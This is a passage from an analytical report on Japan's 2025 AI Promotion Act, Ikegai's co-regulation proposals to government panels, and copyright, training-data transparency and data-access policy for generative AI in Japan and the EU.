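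The group's table of AI risks lists existing laws for all but one risk, including defamation law for deepfakes and vehicle law for self-driving cars. The exception is the risk of people losing control of artificial general intelligence, AI that matches humans across many kinds of task. But in a 17-country survey that the group cited, only 13 per cent of Japanese respondents thought current rules were enough to make AI safe to use, the lowest share of any country, and 77 per cent wanted AI regulated.

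### Which opinions were Ikegai's

Officials published the group's opinions without naming the speakers. The first opinion in the Cabinet Office's August 2024 minutes starts with a short history of AI risks before and after generative AI, much like the one Ikegai had given the Consumer Commission in March. The speaker then asked for risk-based rules, co-regulation by government and business through both soft and hard law, and international consistency.

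Ikegai's name also comes first among the ordinary members on the attendance list, and the opinions seem to follow the order of that list, in two passes. He was probably the speaker, but this is an inference.

The papers that members submitted for the meeting do not settle it. They came from Ryutaro Okada of the Japan Deep Learning Association, Susumu Hirano of Chuo University, AISI's director Akiko Murakami, and Fumiko Kudo of Osaka University. Kudo's paper helps a little with the order of speakers, because its three points reappear as the eighth opinion, where the second run seems to begin.

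The word "co-regulation" is weak evidence by itself, because another speaker used it in August for a narrower scheme. Under that scheme, the state would limit new law for now and monitor developers of AI models, who would report regularly on their risk management and on serious incidents. Two of Ikegai's co-authors from February, Keiji Tonomura and Atsushi Okada, also attended. After the hearing of 10 September, an unnamed person said that Japan should design its AI rules together with technical standards, but that equality and human dignity also needed concrete codes of conduct. That fits Ikegai's concern about who takes part in standard-setting.

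### What the Act does

The government sent the bill to the Diet, Japan's parliament, on 28 February 2025. It had 28 articles, as Shinnosuke Fukuoka, a lawyer and member of the study group, noted in his newsletter *AI新法を読み解く* (2025). The Diet passed it on 28 May. Part of it took effect on 4 June and the rest on 1 September, according to Cabinet Office slides from November 2025.

The government's one-page summary sets out the main elements:

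- An AI Strategy Headquarters, led by the prime minister and made up of all the ministers, coordinates policy and can ask other public bodies to cooperate.
- The government adopts an AI Basic Plan for research, development and use.
- It draws up a guideline on proper development and use, in line with international norms (Article 13).
- It collects information, analyses cases in which AI has harmed people's rights or interests, considers countermeasures, and gives businesses guidance and advice (Article 16).
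- Businesses must cooperate with these measures.
- The government must review the law and act on the results where necessary.

One Asia Lawyers Group pointed out in an August 2026 newsletter that in practice only Article 7, which contains the duty to cooperate, is addressed to companies. The Act has no penalty for companies that ignore this duty.

Suppose a foreign developer offers a capable model in Japan, publishes nothing about its risks and disregards the guideline. The Act would work roughly like this:

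1. The developer commits no offence, because the guideline is not binding.
2. Officials notice the problem through a survey, or because the model has harmed someone, and ask the developer for information. It has a legal duty to cooperate but pays no penalty if it stays silent.
3. Officials analyse the case with whatever information they can find elsewhere, and advise the developer to change its practice.
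4. If the developer ignores the advice, officials can warn other businesses and the public about the risk. Customers may leave, which is the reputational pressure that Ikegai considers weak in Japan.
5. If the developer has also broken another law, for example on privacy, the authority responsible for that law can use its own powers.
6. If such cases pile up, the government can use the review clause to propose stronger duties.

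The early steps may well be enough for a Japanese company that values its relations with ministries, but a foreign developer with no office or large customers in Japan has little to fear before step five.

### The Act by Ikegai's own test

Ikegai usually identifies co-regulation by whether the law backs private rules. A web search found no article or interview in which he assesses the Act as a whole, so applying this test to the Act is this report's analysis, not his stated view. The February outline is a useful comparison.

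| | February 2024 outline | AI Promotion Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Designated developers of frontier models | Businesses in general |
| Main duty | Seven specific duties, including safety testing | Cooperation with government measures |
| Who writes the details | Companies or industry bodies | The government, in a guideline |
| Reporting | Regular | No fixed schedule |
| Response to a breach | Correction, inspection, surcharges or criminal penalties | Guidance and advice |

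The Act does provide some legal backing. The guideline rests on a statute, officials have a legal basis for investigating, and companies have a duty to cooperate. A ministry has less than this when it informally pressures a trade body. Ikegai's definition also doesn't require penalties, and the review clause provides some "shadow of regulation".

The private sector has a smaller role in the arrangement. The government writes the guideline, and the summary mentions no requirement for companies or industry bodies to turn it into detailed rules of their own. Companies that follow the guideline also do not gain the legal certainty that a harmonised standard gives in the EU. The Act could therefore develop into co-regulation, but for now it is closer to official soft law backed by a statute. Codes written by developers would bring it closer to Ikegai's definition of co-regulation, and he asked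 for something similar within weeks of the Act's full entry into force.

### Hirano and the laws Japan already has

Some members defended the overall approach. In December 2024, one member called it the best available for now because it leaves most risks to existing laws and covers the rest with a new AI law. The member thought a "Japanese model" distinct from the EU's could attract AI companies, but said the government would have to keep checking and improving it. Matsuo likewise rejected a simple choice between hard and soft law, and pointed to the government's new power to investigate.

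The sharpest criticism in the minutes concerns recruitment. In August a member said that AI was sorting student job applicants without good evidence that its predictions were right. In December a member raised the subject again, objecting especially to software marketed as able to read emotions from faces. The member asked ministries to check whether employers using such tools were obeying existing law, and called for new laws or guidelines if the checks exposed gaps. The member also cited an OECD principle that people harmed by an AI decision should be able to challenge it, and doubted that Japanese employers respected it.

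This was very probably Hirano, who had submitted a slide on that same principle in August. The minutes give no name, however.

The two sides disagree less than they appear to, since both start from existing law. The critic argued that an existing law protects nobody until a ministry applies it to AI, and that some ministries were much less active than others. That is a strong objection to relying on the interim report's table. Officials added labour law to the table after the public consultation, but a job applicant still needs somebody to find out how an employer's software reached its decision.

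### What Ikegai told the expert panel

Ikegai's opinions are easier to trace from September 2025, because the expert panel on the Basic Plan and the guideline publishes summaries of its discussions under members' names. Matsuo again chairs the panel, which has 16 members and does not include Hirano.

At the first meeting, on 19 September 2025, Ikegai asked the government to check across all fields whether existing law copes with AI risks, and named deepfakes and labour as examples. This was similar to the request about recruitment. He also wanted the government to identify and reform rules that hinder the use of AI. He thought a cross-sector law like the AI Promotion Act could help sort out duties that overlap between statutes.

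For the Article 13 guideline, he asked the government to build on existing guidelines and to write a concrete code of conduct for foundation model developers that meet certain conditions. He suggested the Hiroshima AI Process and the EU's code of practice as models. The idea resembles the February outline's provisions on designated developers, but without the penalties. He also wanted the guideline to explain how the Act works with copyright law.

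In November, in keeping with his theory, he turned to what happens after drafting. He said the government should monitor whether businesses follow the guideline, and that providers of influential models needed more specific guidance and a way to report progress. He also wanted numerical targets for safety as well as for AI use, with AISI's budget and staff measured against those of similar bodies in America and Europe. Murakami, who runs AISI, agreed that it had fewer people than its British counterpart.

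Miho Naganuma of the electronics company NEC was more cautious about extra duties. She warned that requirements unique to Japan would raise costs for international companies, and asked for a simple guideline in line with global ones. She also wanted the government to give credit for voluntary openness instead of collecting only reports of accidents. Her proposal would strengthen the reputational incentive but do little about a developer that reports nothing, which Ikegai's monitoring would at least identify.

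On 5 December Ikegai said the guideline needed wide publicity, a link to government purchasing and a clear relationship with Article 16. The purchasing link would strengthen step four of the example, because a developer that ignored advice could lose public contracts. He also asked for continued monitoring and a regular forum for the government and influential companies to exchange information.

Some of these ideas entered policy. Naganuma said that the draft guideline included elements of the Hiroshima AI Process reporting framework, under which developers publish what they do about risk. The Digital Agency promised to consider the panel's points on procurement when it revised its own purchasing guideline. Other members had asked for similar things, so the credit is not Ikegai's alone. The minutes do not show the panel agreeing to a separate code for foundation model developers or to compulsory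 progress reports.

The AI Strategy Headquarters adopted the guideline on 19 December 2025. According to One Asia Lawyers Group, the cabinet approved a second Basic Plan on 14 July 2026 that commits the government to constantly reviewing the system, including the Act itself. That leaves room for the firmer duties Ikegai has proposed, although Cabinet Office slides from the same month emphasize AI for particular industries and for robots. A search found no remarks by Ikegai from 2026, so his view of the second plan is unclear.

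The consultations have become much shorter. The public had four weeks to comment on the interim report but only seven days, from 5 to 11 December, for the full draft of the guideline. In June 2026 新経済連盟 complained that it had less than a week for the draft of the second plan, and asked for about a month. Such short periods are hard to reconcile with Ikegai's call for broad participation in guidelines, because a week is hardly enough for a consumer group run by volunteers, even if a trade association with policy staff can manage.

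## Training data, copyright and access to data

In Japan, developers can in most cases train a model on books, articles and pictures without asking permission. Ikegai explained why in slides from June 2023, which divide the copyright questions into a training stage and an output stage.

Article 30-4 of the Copyright Act, which covers training, generally allows people to copy works for data analysis and other purposes that do not involve enjoying the thoughts or feelings a work expresses. They may copy only as much as they need, and the exception does not apply where the copying would unreasonably harm the copyright holder's interests. Using AI-generated material can infringe copyright if it is similar to an existing work and derived from it.

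### A novelist's books at both stages

Suppose a developer trains a model on a huge collection of text that includes one novelist's books. A user later asks the model for a new chapter, and it produces a close imitation of the novelist's latest novel.

The developer copied the books to extract statistical patterns, so Article 30-4 would normally cover the training, and the developer would need no permission and owe her nothing. That could change if the developer then trained the model further on her books alone. In March 2024 a subcommittee of Japan's Council for Cultural Affairs published its non-binding view of the law, *AIと著作権に関する考え方について*. According to a summary of that view, training on a single creator's works may count as partly intended for enjoyment of the creative expression they share, in which case Article 30-4 would not apply. Article 30-4 also does not cover copying that competes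 with the market for a database prepared for analysis, such as one sold by her publisher.

The imitation is a separate question, because output can infringe copyright even if the training was lawful. Copyright protects expression but not style, so a chapter that shares only her themes and tone would probably not infringe. A chapter that reproduces her distinctive wording or the detailed expression of a scene might be similar enough to infringe. She would also have to show that the chapter was derived from her work, which in the subcommittee's view a court may infer from the similarity. The developer itself would be more likely to be held responsible for infringement if it knew that it was training on pirated copies.

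In 2023 Ikegai asked whether the law should define "unreasonable harm" in more detail. The subcommittee's document provides some of that detail, but it is soft law. He also asked whether Japan should let rightholders opt out of commercial training and whether it should legislate for compensation. He was particularly concerned about news, because somebody still has to pay for the reporting a democracy needs even if an AI answer makes it unnecessary to click on the article.

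### The opt-out and the training summary in the EU

The EU's 2019 copyright directive already has an opt-out. Research organisations may copy works for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, if they have lawful access to them. Others, including commercial developers, may do the same unless the rightholder has reserved the right, which for online material is normally done in a form that software can read. The novelist could have kept her books out of a commercial training set, or demanded a licence fee, if she had acted before the copying and the developer had respected her choice.

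The AI Act supports the opt-out by requiring providers of general-purpose AI models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including the opt-out, and to publish a summary of their training data. In his 2023 slides, Ikegai described an earlier draft that limited the summary to copyrighted data, and noted that the summary would work in combination with the opt-out. A novelist may learn from the summary which large collections a developer used, but it need not list every book. The European Parliament returned to the subject in a resolution of 10 March 2026, *Le droit d'auteur et l'intelligence artificielle générative*.

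### Joining copyright law to the AI Promotion Act

At the expert panel in September 2025, Ikegai asked that the Article 13 guideline cover copyright. According to the panel's minutes, he said that other countries increasingly valued a co-regulatory approach that combines copyright law with a statute on the duties of AI businesses.

The minutes record only this outline, but the EU arrangement suggests how it could work. Copyright law gives the novelist a claim after an infringement, when the developer holds most of the evidence. A statute on AI businesses can require the developer to keep records and disclose some of them beforehand, and industry can work out the details. This is also relevant to Harada's 2021 question about soft law on private rights. An agency could oversee the disclosure while courts still decided who had infringed.

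Japan's copyright law has no general opt-out from training, and the AI Promotion Act contains no specific duty to disclose training data. A guideline can describe how the two laws relate, but it cannot create an opt-out or a disclosure duty.

Another panel member, Yohei Sadoshima, who runs the creators' agency Cork, wanted transparency about training data and a central body to handle licences and payments, as JASRAC does for music. Atsushi Okada, also a panel member and Ikegai's co-author on the February 2024 outline, thought courts should settle individual disputes. At a meeting in December, he supported keeping the current Copyright Act while developing transparency. At the same meeting, Ikegai repeated his proposal and asked the government to quickly incorporate the work of its Intellectual Property Strategy Headquarters into the guideline and the operation of the Act.

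### The code on intellectual property and transparency

That work produced a code for generative AI businesses. The government published a draft on 26 December 2025 and adopted the final version on 25 August 2026, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Govt Urges AI Firms to Disclose Learning Data* (2026). There is no good evidence that Ikegai wrote or inspired it. He is not among the members named in the August minutes of the study group that discussed it, and the headquarters' secretariat told the expert panel that disclosure by AI businesses was already in its 2025 plan.

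The code uses "comply or explain", a method borrowed from corporate governance. A firm either follows a principle or publishes its reasons for not doing so. The Cabinet Office's *Principles-Code for Protection of Intellectual Property Protection and Transparency*, an English translation of the final text, sets out three principles:

| Principle | Who can use it | What the firm should provide |
|---|---|---|
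| 1 | Everyone | A public outline of its models, training data and web crawlers (programs that collect pages), and of how it protects intellectual property |
| 2 | People in legal proceedings or preparing for them, and their lawyers | An answer on whether the training data include a web address or similar reference that they supply |
| 3 | Users who have generated something with the service | The same kind of answer about a page with identical or similar content, if they promise not to use it in legal proceedings |

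Under the first principle, firms should also report on steps such as respecting paywalls, avoiding pirate sites, keeping training logs and filtering out infringing material. The code covers foreign firms that offer services in Japan. Firms that accept the code notify the Cabinet Office, which publishes a list of them but does not review what they submit or answer questions from third parties.

Under the second principle, the novelist would give the developer the address of a page containing her work, show that she was preparing a case, explain why she was asking and promise to use the answer only for that purpose. The developer would then say whether its data included that address, if it could check easily. According to a footnote, she cannot ask more generally whether her novel is in the data. If the developer obtained the novel from a pirate site she had never heard of, she would learn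 very little from a truthful "no" about her publisher's site. She could still question the developer or seek its documents through court procedures.

### Objections from business and rightholders

The month-long consultation on the draft code drew 2,161 comments, 99 of them from companies or organisations. In January 2026 新経済連盟, the Japan Association of New Economy, objected to nearly every part. It asked which article of the AI Promotion Act the code was based on, and pointed out that parliament had warned against excessive burdens and disclosure in a resolution accompanying the Act. It argued that a firm building a service on somebody else's model cannot know what went into the training data, that details of crawlers and model design could help competitors and attackers, and that answering individual requests would be costly for start-ups. The association also feared that investors and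 customers would consider a firm dishonest if it explained instead of complying, which would make the voluntary code compulsory in practice.

It added that the code would do little for creators, because a description of a model's architecture does not help anyone prove infringement. That is largely right about architecture, but the information on crawlers and data sources is more useful to a rightholder.

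At an April hearing recorded in 内閣官房's *AI時代の知的財産権検討会（第11回）* (2026), the software industry group BSA objected that models do not store their training data, so nobody can trace an output back to one web address. But the second principle concerns whether an address was in the data, and a developer with good crawl records could answer that without tracing any output. The Japan Intellectual Property Association made the stronger point that a firm expecting to be sued has little reason to volunteer evidence against itself.

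Rightholders at the hearing wanted a code with more force. The Japan Newspaper Publishers and Editors Association said that some crawlers ignored robots.txt, the file that lists pages they should not visit, and that publishers could not negotiate licences without knowing who used their articles. It wanted the government to press foreign firms in particular, and to legislate quickly if they did not improve. CODA, which fights piracy of Japanese content abroad, had been in talks with OpenAI over its video generator Sora 2. CODA compared its position to that of a children's baseball team facing a major league side. It wanted firms to disclose whether a particular work was in their data, not just whether a web address was.

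Most of the changes in the final text favoured business. At the August meeting, described in 内閣官房's *AI時代の知的財産権検討会（第13回）* (2026), officials said they had removed a reference to the EU AI Act, exempted some specialised and internal systems, and stated that firms need not disclose trade secrets or sensitive security information. They also deleted an exception for open-source software that both businesses and rightholders had questioned. BSA (2026) welcomed the narrower scope and the protection for sensitive information. A member speaking for venture companies asked whether a small firm could cite lack of money as its explanation, and officials replied that cost alone would not normally be enough.

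Atsushi Okada, who also sits on this study group, still doubted that firms would voluntarily answer requests during a dispute. Officials hoped that some would, especially when the AI firm was not the defendant, and said they might need to consider legislation later.

The Cabinet Office will not check submissions under the code, which is a clear weakness by Ikegai's standards. This makes reputation the main incentive, and the final text weakens it by urging people not to criticise a firm immediately just because it withholds some items. A developer can therefore explain why it has not met the hardest requests and face little consequence. The code allows for revision if the results are poor, but officials will have trouble judging them if nobody reviews the disclosures.

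### Opening archives to AI

Disclosure and opt-outs deal with data that developers can already reach, but Ikegai has also argued that law can increase the supply. In slides from 2023, he distinguished laws that protect data, such as copyright and privacy law, from laws that make more of it usable. He named medical data and the text of the National Diet Library's 25 million volumes as possible sources, and asked how much to release and to whom. He was then a director of the Japan Society for Digital Archive, an academic society.

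By September 2025 he had a firmer proposal. He told the expert panel that trustworthy AI that reflects Japanese culture and customs needs plenty of good Japanese data, and that much of this data lies unused in the digital archives of libraries, museums, broadcasters and scholarly publishers. He called these holdings "quasi-public" data. According to the minutes of the November meeting, he asked the government to treat the National Diet Library as part of the country's data infrastructure. Earlier in that meeting, the Digital Agency had said it was considering cooperation with the library.

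Kimi Onoda, the minister for AI strategy, replied that much had to happen first, since someone must convert paper holdings into a form AI can learn from. Her point is more about the proposal's cost and speed than its merit. Scanning alone is not enough, because errors in converting old print to text would end up in the training data. A public library could do this work once for every developer, which would help smaller Japanese firms most.

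### What the EU Data Act opens up

Companies hold another large supply of data. The EU Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives users of connected products access to the data those products generate. Ikegai moderated a discussion of EU data law with the attorney Noriya Ishikawa and the patent attorney Yuichi Saho for the July 2024 issue of the law journal *Jurist*. The abstract of Ikegai (2024), in *The world pursued by EU data law*, lists three main subjects but attributes no opinion to any of the speakers:

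- Contracts between firms: a factory that uses a connected machine can have its data passed to another company, such as an independent repairer. The Act also protects firms from unfair data terms that a stronger party imposes on them.
- Sharing with government: public bodies can demand data from companies in cases of exceptional need, such as a natural disaster.
- Data processing services: cloud providers must make it easier for customers to switch to a competitor.

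Ikegai's interest in the Act is clearer in the 2023 slides, which present the bill as an example of law that makes more data usable between firms and for public purposes. The same approach could matter to Japan because, as Masaya Mori of the advertising group Hakuhodo DY told the expert panel, Japanese manufacturers hold large amounts of engineering data that American technology companies have not yet organised. But the Data Act mainly concerns data from machines and services. It would not give access to a library's novels or a broadcaster's programmes, which raise copyright questions that sensor readings usually do not.

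### Access against control

Wider access to training data can conflict with stronger control for rightholders. Tomoaki Watanabe of the International University of Japan examines this conflict in *生成AIをめぐるデータガバナンス*. Free use of training data lowers the cost of development, which should increase competition and help people find new uses for AI. But some people whose works are used may lose income, and Watanabe cautions that the case for openness depends on assumptions about markets, technology and ethics that could change. In *生成AIとメディアのエコシステム構築に向けた法的課題*, Satoshi Narihara of Kyushu University looks for an arrangement in which media companies provide data for AI and share in the benefit.

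The conflict is smallest for government documents and works whose copyright has expired, since opening them takes nothing from a living author. Transparency can also serve both aims, because publishers who can see who uses their material can offer licences, which give developers a lawful supply of better data. Ikegai's two proposals complement each other here, since public archives would add to the supply of data and AI businesses would have to disclose how they use it.

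They fit less well for books still in copyright. If a national library gave developers clean text for free, it could destroy the market for databases that publishers might otherwise sell, a harm the subcommittee's reading of Article 30-4 is meant to prevent. But a broad opt-out could leave large gaps in the Japanese data that Ikegai wants to expand, and wealthy foreign developers would find it easiest to buy licences to fill them.

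If the library supplied the novelist's books for training, the disclosure duties Ikegai favours could let her find out. In his remarks to the panel, he did not resolve whether she could refuse or would be paid, which were questions he had raised in 2023.
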